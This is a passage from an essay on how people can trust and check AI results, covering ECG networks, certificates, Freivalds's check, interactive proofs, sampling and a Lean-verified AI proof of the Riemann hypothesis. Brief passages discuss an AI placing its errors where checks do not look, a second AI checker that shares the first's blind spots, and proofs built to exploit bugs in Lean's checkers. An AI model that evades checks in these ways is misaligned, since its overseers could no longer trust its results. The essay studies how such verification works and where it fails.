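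- Robustness: researchers see whether a range of different models gives the same result. They could train several ECG networks in different ways, but would then face Goldman's problem of whether the networks' mistakes are independent.
- Past successes and failures: the network's results in hospitals count for or against it, at least for similar patients.
- Expert knowledge: cardiologists can judge whether a test used suitable patients, but not whether the network read an ECG correctly. Durán and Formanek consider this source rather weak by itself even in ordinary simulations.

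Whether the network is reliable also depends on what the doctor concludes from it. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 20 of whom had a heart this weak, most of the network's flags were wrong, but about 99.7% of its all-clears were right. An all-clear is therefore a good basis for believing that a patient's heart is not this weak, while a flag justifies believing only that the patient's chance of having such a weak heart is about 11%, up from 2%.

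Durán and Formanek also require people to have reasons for thinking that the tests are reliable, and admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. With the ECG network, the chain soon reaches an ultrasound scan of the heart, which cardiologists can examine for themselves. Hardwig's condition therefore matters much less in this case, because somebody has evidence of how often the network's flags are right, even though nobody can explain them. Where people have no independent way to find the right answer, computational reliabilism gives them much weaker grounds for trust.

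Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that none of the existing accounts, including Durán and Formanek's, fits easily with how scientists trust one another. Koskinen objects that scientific trust requires someone who can answer for the result. A physicist on the 99-author paper could ask a colleague to defend a measurement, and the colleague could do so or admit a mistake. The ECG network's engineers can answer for the data they used, and the researchers for how they ran their tests, but no one can answer for why the network flagged a particular patient.

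Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked, and they had good reason to believe that it relieved pain. This is a fairly strong argument that a doctor can have good reason to believe an AI's result without knowing how the AI reached it. It is a weaker reply to Koskinen, because scientists also need to correct one another, and it is hard to correct reasoning that nobody can state.

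### How much control scientists keep

In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) argues that Humphreys is too pessimistic about machine learning. Ratti adapts two conditions from the debate about meaningful human control of autonomous weapons. "Tracking" means that a scientific tool or method responds to the standards that scientists in the field accept. "Tracing" means that at least one scientist can explain, by those standards, how the tool or method reached its result. The more fully a tool meets both conditions, the more control scientists have. The polymerase chain reaction, a standard way of copying DNA, can meet both well because biologists understand each step and have benchmarks for it.

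Neural networks are harder to understand because they construct their own internal features, which may not match any concept that people have, and spread each feature over many parts of the network. Ratti accepts this but argues that it matters only for some scientific goals. To explain how a cancer develops, biologists would have to match the parts of a model to the parts of a cell, which they cannot do with a large network. But to sort tumours into types, they only need to compare the network's classifications with clinical and laboratory measurements.

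Ratti also points out that people make most of the choices that shape a network, such as defining the problem, selecting the data and deciding which mistakes matter most. For example, a hospital that uses the ECG network on those 1,000 patients will miss about 3 weak hearts and order about 140 unnecessary scans, while a hospital that doesn't screen them will miss all 20. Using the network makes sense if missing one weak heart is worse than ordering about eight unnecessary scans. A person has to make that judgement, and can make it without knowing how the network analyses an ECG.

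This seems right, but one of Ratti's own examples shows its limits. A network may learn to classify medical images as cancerous from non-medical information accidentally left in them. It could then match every laboratory result in a test where the images contain the same information, but fail at a hospital where they don't. Scientists can be confident in a classifier they cannot follow only if they also test it on data from elsewhere.

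Ratti also worries that machine learning may change what scientists try to do. Molecular biologists have traditionally wanted to explain how things work. If their best tools can classify and predict but not explain, biologists may come to put classification and prediction first.

### When to accept an AI's answer

Lange considers what someone should do when an AI is known to be more reliable than they are. One option is to set aside their own reasons completely and adopt the AI's answer, since overriding it can lower accuracy. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and a person can only guess. If the person ignores the AI in a random 10% of cases and guesses instead, overall accuracy drops to 86%.

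Lange nevertheless rejects complete deference. The AI may have missed something that the user knows, and its success can make it look infallible. People who rely on it for most of what they see may struggle to notice when it goes wrong. Many systems also give no reasons, so users who set aside their own reasons are left without any.

Lange therefore proposes that people treat the AI's answer as a strong reason to be weighed with their others. If an AI has proved its reliability, they should accept its answer by default, but hold back in any of four situations:

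- The question is outside the area in which the AI has proved itself.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same mistakes.
- A human or another AI of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the AI has plausibly not considered.

People can apply these tests even when they cannot do the task themselves. A doctor can see that a patient is a child and that researchers tested the network only on adults. The doctor may also know that the patient is short of breath, or that a nurse attached the electrodes in the wrong places. Repeated mistakes are harder to notice because the hospital can find them only if it keeps comparing the network's answers with ultrasound scans, including scans of some patients the network cleared.

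Disagreement is the hardest test to use. If a cardiologist sees nothing wrong with an ECG that the network has flagged, that reading isn't reliable enough to count against the network, because the network is used to detect what cardiologists miss. A normal ultrasound scan, however, should settle the matter against the network.

Lange hopes that watching for such problems will also keep experts in practice. This could help cardiologists stay good at reading ultrasound scans, but it cannot preserve a skill that nobody has.

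In 2025, Lange thought few AI systems had earned this kind of default acceptance. To earn it, a system needs a sustained record of accuracy, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when they should not accept its output. Systems that read one kind of medical image come closest, if they have been through rigorous clinical testing and doctors can question odd results. Lange considers it reasonable to distrust systems that fall short of these standards, and does not attribute such distrust to a dislike of new technology.

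## How can people check work they could not have done?

An AI's good track record makes it likely that its next answer is right. For some tasks, people can get stronger evidence by checking the answer itself, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem* gives the example of 13,717,421, which is the product of two smaller numbers that few people could find. Someone who tried each prime number in turn would need about 500 divisions, but a person who is told that the numbers are 3,607 and 3,803 can confirm it with one multiplication.

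### Answers that come with their own evidence

People can also check the factors of numbers that nobody could factor by hand. RSA, a common encryption method, is secure only as long as attackers cannot split a very large number into its two prime factors. Researchers measure this danger with a set of challenge numbers, and on 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis factored one of them, RSA-896, with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the computing ran on idle graphics processors.

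Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, prints the 270-digit number, its two factors of 135 digits each, and almost nothing else. Nobody needs anything else to check the result. A laptop can multiply the factors in well under a second. With pencil and paper it would take about 18,000 small multiplications, or roughly a week of afternoons. Anyone can do a little of the check now: the factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 is 449,391, which ends in the same three digits as RSA-896. (This would catch most wrong answers, but not all.)

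A certificate is extra evidence that makes an answer easier to check than to find. For example, the factors of the number RSA-896 are a certificate that it is not prime. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes programs that deliver a certificate with every answer, which the user checks with a second, simpler program. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* points out that only this second program needs careful examination, and it may be simple enough for people to prove that it has no errors. Lean, a program that checks machine-written proofs, applies the same idea to mathematics.

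A certificate also lets people check an answer without trusting anyone's account of how they found it. Sixteen days before RSA-896 was factored, another researcher factored RSA-260. Hall doubts, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, that the method was really just "good old pencil and paper", but anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, whatever the method was.

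Checking a pair of factors takes one multiplication, however hard they were to find. Finding them is getting easier. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, lists three RSA challenge numbers that were factored in 2026 and attributes this to faster implementations of an established method. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers have also made 1024-bit numbers, the next size up, easier to attack. The 2048-bit numbers that are now standard remain too large to factor.

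A certificate can show that a result is correct, but it cannot explain why. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) separates correctness from the acceptance that comes from understanding.

### The class NP

Roughly, a yes-or-no question belongs to the class that computer scientists call NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or its cube. A question belongs to the class P if a computer can find the answer quickly without a certificate.

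*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up only 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying every group of 300. In a network of only a million people, the number of possible groups of 300 has 1,186 digits.

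The P versus NP problem is whether every question in NP is also in P. If so, finding these answers is never fundamentally harder than checking them. The problem was still open in December 2026. Fortnow believes that the two classes are different but does not expect to live to see a proof. The gap between finding and checking is well supported by experience, but nobody has proved that it exists for problems like these. People may not have discovered the quick methods yet.

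Proving whether P equals NP might change little in practice. Computational Complexity notes that P could equal NP through a method too slow for anyone to use. P and NP could also differ while neural networks still did well on the cases people care about.

A more serious limit for anyone relying on AI is that problems in NP are guaranteed to have a short certificate only when the answer is "yes". If an AI reports that a network contains no group of 300 mutual friends, nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that could always prove such a claim. People often want AI to show that something is absent, such as a security flaw in a program.

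Some questions have certificates for both answers. Mehlhorn's *Certifying Algorithms* uses the example of colouring a network with two colours so that no two linked points match. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables with no enemies at the same table. If this is possible, the seating plan proves it. If it is impossible, there will be a ring with an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. The host would have to alternate between tables around the ring, which would put the last guest at the same table as the first, who is their enemy. The host can check either certificate without knowing how the program found it.

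### Random tests

A computer can also check some answers that have no certificate, if people will accept a tiny chance of error. The standard example is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The ordinary method for multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns works out n² entries, each with n multiplications, so it takes about n³ steps, as *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains. With 10,000 rows and columns, that is a trillion multiplications. Faster methods exist, but all known ones take noticeably more than n² steps.

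In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check a machine's claim that A times B equals C, where all three are n × n matrices, in about n² steps. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) describes the check.

1. Flip a coin n times, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, to make a random list r.
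2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Compare the two results. If they differ anywhere, C is wrong. If they match, flip new coins and go again.

Each round multiplies a table by a list three times, which takes about 3n² steps for tables with n rows. For the tables with 10,000 rows, 20 rounds take about six billion steps, roughly 170 times fewer than redoing the work by the ordinary method.

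A correct C always passes. A wrong one fails each round with a probability of at least one half, and the reason is short. Let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that is not zero, say in row i and column j. In that row, the difference between the two results in step 4 is

$$D_{ij}\,r_j + s$$

where s is the contribution of all the other coin flips. Whatever s is, the coin for $r_j$ can come up 0 or 1, and the two outcomes give different totals. At most one of those totals can be zero, so at least half the time the mistake shows up. After 20 rounds, the chance that a wrong answer has passed every time is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

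A small case from Ji and colleagues shows why the coins matter:

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}2&3\\3&4\end{bmatrix},\quad B=\begin{bmatrix}1&-6\\1&6\end{bmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{bmatrix}5&6\\7&6\end{bmatrix},\quad C=\begin{bmatrix}6&5\\6&7\end{bmatrix}$$

Here a memory fault has swapped the two columns of C, so all four entries are wrong. An older check, which compares only the row and column totals, misses the error because every total is still right. In Freivalds's check, the coins 1 and 0 give (5, 7) for the true product and (6, 6) for C, which exposes the error. The coins 0 and 1 also expose it, but 0 and 0, or 1 and 1, do not. Each round therefore has a one-in-two chance of missing the error, and the chance that 20 independent rounds all miss it is about one in a million.

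A check that always looks in the same places can never find some mistakes. Choosing at random where to look gives the check a chance of catching any mistake, provided that nobody can predict the choices. A machine that knew them in advance could produce a wrong answer that passed.

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this check to language models. A remote server runs Llama 4, a model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training). A laptop checks the server's multiplications, though it could never run the model itself. The laptop checks 7 to 15 tokens, or fragments of words, per second. The check establishes that the answer came from the model the user asked for, but the answer may still be false.

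### Proof by questioning

Freivalds's check requires someone to do some of the arithmetic. People can sometimes test a claim about something they cannot perceive, if they can ask questions.

Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person holds the balls behind their back and secretly flips a coin to decide whether to swap them. They show the balls again and ask, "Did I swap them?" A friend who sees the colours will always know. A friend who is bluffing can only guess, and will be right half the time whatever strategy they use. The chance of surviving two rounds is a quarter, and the chance of surviving 20 is

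$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

The colour-blind person still cannot see any difference, but they now have excellent evidence that one exists. The test works because they know whether they swapped the balls, so they know the right answer each time they ask. Researchers can do something similar by hiding items with known answers among an AI's work.

The test shows only that the friend can tell the balls apart. If one ball has a scratch, the friend might be relying on that, much as an AI may classify medical images by non-medical information left in them.

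Computer scientists call an exchange like this an interactive proof. A checker with limited time uses coin flips to help question a "prover", which may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The prover must be able to convince the checker of any true claim but have very little chance of convincing it of a false one. The class IP contains all the yes-or-no questions for which a prover can convince the checker this way when the answer is "yes".

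Around 1990, Adi Shamir built on work by Lund, Karloff, Fortnow and Nisan to prove that IP is the same as another class, PSPACE. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can settle using memory no greater than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. This includes everything in NP and also the "no" answers that NP leaves out. In principle, a powerful enough prover could convince a modest computer that a network contains no group of 300 mutual friends, or that a player can force a win from some position in the board game Hex, where writing out a reply to every possible line of play could take far too long.

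This is a remarkable result, since it means that a weak checker can get reliable answers from a much stronger machine that it does not trust. But it assumes a good deal:

- The question has an exact mathematical statement. Nobody knows how to write "this patient has a weak heart" in that form.
- The prover can work out the replies. The theorem allows it unlimited computing power, and a real AI might know the answer without being able to prove it this way.
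- The checker follows the procedure exactly, and the prover cannot predict its coin flips.

The checker would also have to be a computer program that people trust, since the exchange can involve far more arithmetic than a person could do.

### Waiting for the outcome or measuring another way

Most of what people ask of AI is about the world rather than mathematics, and they usually have to check those answers against what happened.

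Forecasts are the simplest work to check, as long as someone records them beforehand. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. If an AI gives ten events a 90% chance each and nine of them happen, its score is 0.09. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25.

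A good score can be meaningless if the task is easy. Someone who predicts every morning that no hurricane will strike Miami that day will almost always be right. People checking the work therefore have to compare its score with that of a simple rule or an older method, as hurricane forecasters do when they compare AI forecasts with those of physics-based models.

When a fact already exists but people cannot see it, a different instrument may reveal it. Ultrasound does this for the electrocardiogram network, and a finer scan did it for one of the Herculaneum scrolls. The second method must be accurate as well as independent. If ultrasound gave the wrong answer for 5% of patients, a perfect network would appear to be wrong for those same patients.

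Which cases people measure also matters. Of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, the network clears about 843, including 3 with a very weak heart. A hospital that scans only the people the network flags will find none of the 3. Scanning 100 of the cleared patients at random would still miss all 3 about two times in three.

### Checking a sample

When people can judge any single item but there are too many to check them all, they can check a random sample. Suppose an AI sorts ten million items, and a person checks 3,000 of them and finds no mistakes. At ten seconds per item, this takes a little over eight hours.

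If the AI's error rate were 0.1%, each item would have a 99.9% chance of being right, so the chance of finding 3,000 correct items in a row would be

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

If a random sample of 3,000 items contains no errors, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the overall error rate is below about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of that size would be free of errors only about 5% of the time, and at any higher rate it would be even less likely. In general, an error-free sample of n items puts the limit at about 3/n.

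If a person checks 3,000 randomly chosen items in a day and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 0.1%, almost regardless of how many items there are in total. But if there are ten million items, the AI could still have made nearly 10,000 mistakes. If the person finds one mistake among the 3,000, the limit rises to about 0.16%, or 16,000 mistakes.

Lowering the limit takes much more work. To be equally confident that the AI makes fewer than ten mistakes in ten million, people would have to check three million items without finding a mistake, which would take one person about four years. People cannot find the last few mistakes by sampling.

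### Where the checks fail

All these methods need either a right answer to compare against or a mathematical test that wrong answers are very unlikely to pass. Sometimes people have neither, as with the collisions that the Large Hadron Collider's trigger discards. Simulated collisions help only a little, because physicists can simulate only what somebody has imagined.

People who cannot tell whether an AI's answer is correct can still check whether its answers contradict each other. A hospital could record the same patient's electrocardiogram twice in ten minutes and give both recordings to a neural network. If the network labels one healthy and the other dangerous, something is wrong. If the results agree, the network may still have made the same mistake twice.

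Some outcomes become known too late to help people check an AI's work. Suppose an AI predicts who will develop heart disease within five years, and its maker replaces it every year. By the time the first full results come in, the maker will have released five newer versions. Doctors will also have treated many of the patients the original version flagged, and if treatment prevents the disease in some of them, those correct warnings will look like false alarms.

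Rare disasters are hard to rule out. To be 95% confident that a system fails catastrophically less than once in a million uses, people need to see about three million uses without a catastrophe. At one use a day, that would take about 8,200 years. An average error rate can also hide the danger, because it counts a misfiled photograph and a missed nuclear alarm as one error each. People can focus some of their checking on the most dangerous kinds of cases, but only if they know which those are.

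Checks that rely on past results become less reliable when conditions change. A sample of July's telescope alerts supports a conclusion about July's alerts, but that conclusion may not hold in December if the camera has developed a new fault. Certificates and Freivalds's check do not have this weakness, because people apply them to each new answer. The factors of RSA-896 would be just as convincing if Claude had never factored anything before. This is a strong reason to prefer such checks where they are available, which is mainly in mathematics and computing.

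Random sampling relies on mistakes being as likely to turn up in the sample as anywhere else. If an AI, or a person using it, can tell which items someone will check, the mistakes may all be in the others. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If a company corrects an AI only on the kinds of items its staff check, the AI may improve on those and get worse at the rest. The obvious precaution is to choose the sample at random after the AI has finished.

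A small random sample will probably miss a single mistake in a large body of work. Merbaum and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to reduce the work in Freivalds's check by looking at only a few entries. If one of 10,000 entries is wrong, checking 20 at random will find it one time in 500. They solved this with an error-correcting code, which mixes the entries together so that one mistake affects many of the coded numbers and checking a few of them is likely to find it. This works because multiplication has a precise structure, and nobody knows how to do the same with ten million judgements about photographs.

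People may also try to save effort by having a second AI check the first. Suppose the first is wrong 5% of the time and the second usually catches 90% of mistakes. If the first AI's mistakes are no harder to catch than usual, only 0.5% of the answers will be wrong and go undetected. But if both AIs learned from the same data, the second may miss the same mistakes the first makes. If it catches only 20% of them, 4% of the answers will be wrong and go undetected, and the people relying on them may feel far safer than they are. Human checkers can also share a system's errors, for example if they learned to recognise a disease from the same mislabelled images.

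### When a check finds a mistake

Finding an error is less useful when nobody can do the work again. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. A worker who finds a mistake does the task again. If the worker always uses the AI, the chance of ending up with a correct result is

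$$p_a + (1-p_a)\,\phi\,p_w$$

where $p_a$ is the chance that the AI is right, $\phi$ is the chance that the worker catches a mistake, and $p_w$ is the chance that the worker then gets it right. In the paper's illustration, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. If the worker catches half of the AI's mistakes, the result is correct about 78% of the time.

For a task that no human can do, $p_w$ is zero, so the formula gives 65% no matter how many mistakes the worker catches. In this model, checking takes effort and is rewarded only when it leads to a correct result, so a rational worker would not check.

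That conclusion is too bleak for real life, because knowing that an answer is wrong is often useful even without a better one. A doctor who learns that an all-clear was mistaken can order another test, and an engineer can leave a machine switched off. But the model does show a practical problem. If an employer pays only for finished work, staff have little reason to stop a bad answer they can't replace, so the employer would have to reward them for stopping it.

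Huang and colleagues also find that a small difference in how well people can check may lead to a large difference in what they do. Someone slightly worse at spotting mistakes may find that checking is no longer worth the effort and stop altogether, without being lazy or trusting the AI too much.

| Method | What it needs | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | An exactly stated question, evidence that is quick to check, and a checker people can trust | Whether it was the right question, why the answer is true, and many "no" answers |
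| Freivalds's check | A matrix product and coin flips that nobody can predict | A tiny chance of error, and whether the calculation was the right one to do |
| Interactive proof | An exactly stated question and a prover able to answer the checker | A tiny chance of error, and anything people cannot put into mathematical form |
| Scoring outcomes | Forecasts recorded beforehand, results that arrive in time, and a simple rule to compare them with | New conditions, rare disasters, and what would have happened otherwise |
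| Independent measurement | A second method that is accurate and does not share the AI's errors | Cases nobody measures, and mistakes in the second method |
| Random sampling | Items that people can judge one at a time, chosen unpredictably | Up to about 10,000 errors in ten million after 3,000 clean checks, and later changes |

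## What does the machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis show?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The problem had been open since 1859. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, and there was no paper for people to read. By the next day, Lean's users and developers had confirmed that it was correct. Nobody yet understood the whole argument, and Alpöge had not mastered all the mathematics in it.

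The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it in terms of chance. Suppose each whole number x had a 1 in ln(x) chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The hypothesis is that the actual number of primes up to n differs from the number predicted this way by not much more than √n, however large n is. For n = 1,000,000, the predicted number is about 78,627 and the actual number is 78,498. The difference is 129, which is well below the square root of a million, 1,000.

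Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the Riemann zeta function, which equals zero at infinitely many points. The claim is that all of these points, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one line. Alpöge's proof also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of closely related functions.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts at the proof. By Alpöge's account, Claude went well beyond his expertise in the later stages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version ran to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge was joking when he first said it ran to more than 250,000.

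### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a proof is a long chain of very small steps. A program called the kernel checks every step, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes it as the small part of Lean that people have to trust. The kernel allows a step only if it is an axiom, repeats something already proved, or follows by one of a few fixed rules. For example, a proof may combine "if A, then B" with "A" to get "B", but the kernel rejects the step unless A is exactly the same statement in both places.

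Everything else in Lean helps people or AI systems write the steps. Mistakes in those parts can't make a false theorem pass, so nobody had to trust Claude.

According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel cannot check whether a theorem is the one its author meant to prove. The manual recommends checking AI-generated code that nobody has reviewed as strictly as code written to deceive.

### The four checks

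Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out four questions to ask about such code eight days earlier, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went through them one by one and expressed "full confidence" in the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts check.)

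Is the statement right? A valid proof is no use if it proves the wrong thing. Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. It looks correct but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. With the Riemann hypothesis, people had dealt with this problem in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, a report on adding these functions to Mathlib, had included a formal statement of the hypothesis in 2025, before there was any proof for it to suit. The statement takes one line:

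$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

That is, wherever the zeta function is zero, apart from the negative even numbers, the real part of s is one half. (The formula excludes 1 because the function has no ordinary value there.)

The code for the Riemann proof compiles, which means that Lean processes every file without an error. Dozens of people compiled it within a day. Compiling a proof can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to give him access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

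Somebody could make a theorem with the right name trivial by redefining a term. To check for this, the community wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

A bug in Lean's kernel could make it accept an invalid proof, so people also ran checkers that other programmers had written in other languages. They ran these checkers on an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not affect.

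Andrew Sutherland of MIT published detailed results on the first day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that compiles only because it adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom. The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. A checker called nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes on 80 threads, and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads.

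A third checker, lean4lean, stopped on five modules because they needed more steps than its default limit allowed, but it passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. The version of con-leche that came with Lean could not process one construction in the proof, so Sutherland used a newer version.

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo also used it for a separate check, described in Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude found the proof, helped to run the tests and wrote con-leche, one of the checkers, but its opinion of the proof played no part in the result. The official kernel and nanoda do not rely on Claude to decide whether a step is valid, and many people compiled the code separately and got the same exported file. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of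 memory can download that file and check it again.

### What people still had to read

To know that the theorem was true, people only had to read its one-line statement and the Mathlib definitions behind it, not the 17 million lines of proof. Experts had already read the statement and the definitions.

Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post, mentions critics who found empty definitions in the middle of the code. Such definitions could mislead someone learning from the proof, but they cannot make the final theorem false, because that theorem uses Mathlib's definitions and the kernel has checked every step leading to it.

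Other theorems leave people with far more to read. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Around 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means. Buzzard, writing on Xena, had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most difficult of them. He also found that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem in Lean, though OpenAI had never claimed that they did. Being told that an AI's work "is checked in Lean" is therefore not enough to know that its main theorem has been proved.

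### Bugs in the checkers

In July 2026, four months before the Riemann proof, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean's kernel accepted only because of a programming mistake in the kernel. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the disproof, because of a different mistake.

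Two checkers with unrelated bugs had therefore passed the same bad proof. Independent checkers make an accidental error very unlikely to get through, but they give less protection against a proof designed to exploit each one's weaknesses. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report. An AI specialised in cybersecurity then helped them find more mistakes in the kernel, all of which nanoda would have caught.

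Breitner had not seen an AI exploit such a bug unless someone had asked it to. But AI systems were getting better at finding bugs and were writing ever longer proofs, so he wanted a checker that had been proved correct. Under his close supervision, Claude wrote one, called con-leche, and proved it consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that "consistent" here means that anything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche's method cannot lead it to accept one unless set theory is inconsistent.

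The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second language, Rust, and proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same method. A bug would now have to affect both languages' software in the same way to go unnoticed. The argument is still partly circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. But for the Riemann proof to be wrong, the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other programmers would all have to wrongly accept it. That is far less likely than an undiscovered mistake in a long proof that only a few people have read.

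### Does a proof have to be understood?

Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so they wanted a proof to do more than confirm it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics or a new connection between existing areas.

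De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should contain ideas that mathematicians can understand, share, discuss and reuse. They also think proof has a special place in knowledge because a person can, in principle, check it without taking anyone's word for it.

One person could not have read all of the original code, because at one minute per line, its 17 million lines would take about 142 working years. Someone who believes the theorem because Lean accepted it has good reasons, but they are reasons to trust the checkers, like a patient's reasons to trust a doctor.

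But mathematicians already rely on one another a great deal. De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians use tools from fields they have not mastered. Mathematicians can even be unsure of their own proofs. Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had "small lingering doubts" about one of his. A team led by Johan Commelin checked that proof in Lean, found that it needed only minor corrections, and simplified it without fully understanding it (Lean, 2026).

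For many purposes it is enough to know that a theorem is true. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". These now hold without the "if". In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers, but he could show that it was always right only by assuming the generalised hypothesis. Someone who uses the test, for example, needs that hypothesis to be true but does not need to know why.

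"Empty triumph" is therefore too harsh a description. Still, the proof added less certainty than it might seem, because AI had already proved a weaker version of the hypothesis earlier in 2026. Aaronson thinks most of the consequences for number theory follow from that weaker version. He expects mathematicians to be satisfied only once they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which may take years.

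Lean does not help people decide which ideas are worth that effort. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich notes that Lean will certify true but uninteresting statements, such as 17 plus 18 equals 35.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar argument after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and a computer took more than a thousand hours to check them.

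In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that before the four-colour proof, mathematicians could survey a proof, which means reading it through and seeing that it worked. Nobody had done this for the computer's part of the four-colour proof, so belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence that the computer and its program were reliable, as belief in a physical theory rests on experiments. In his view, mathematicians could accept the theorem only by changing what they meant by a proof.

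Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon. Simon's early proofs are ordinary, but later he announces results whose proofs he says are too long to write out. The other Martians trust him, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted argument. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer was the same kind of argument, although people had better grounds for trusting the computer.

Claude is rather like Simon, but nobody accepted the Riemann proof on Claude's authority. The evidence for it is better than what Appel and Haken could offer in 1976, when no one had proved that their program was correct. Georges Gonthier removed that doubt in 2005 with a version that the proof assistant Coq could check. But the Riemann proof is a harder case in another way, because people had only a rough idea of its strategy when Alpöge released it. Appel and Haken understood exactly why checking all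 those arrangements would prove their theorem, and left only the routine work to the machine.

### Making the proof readable

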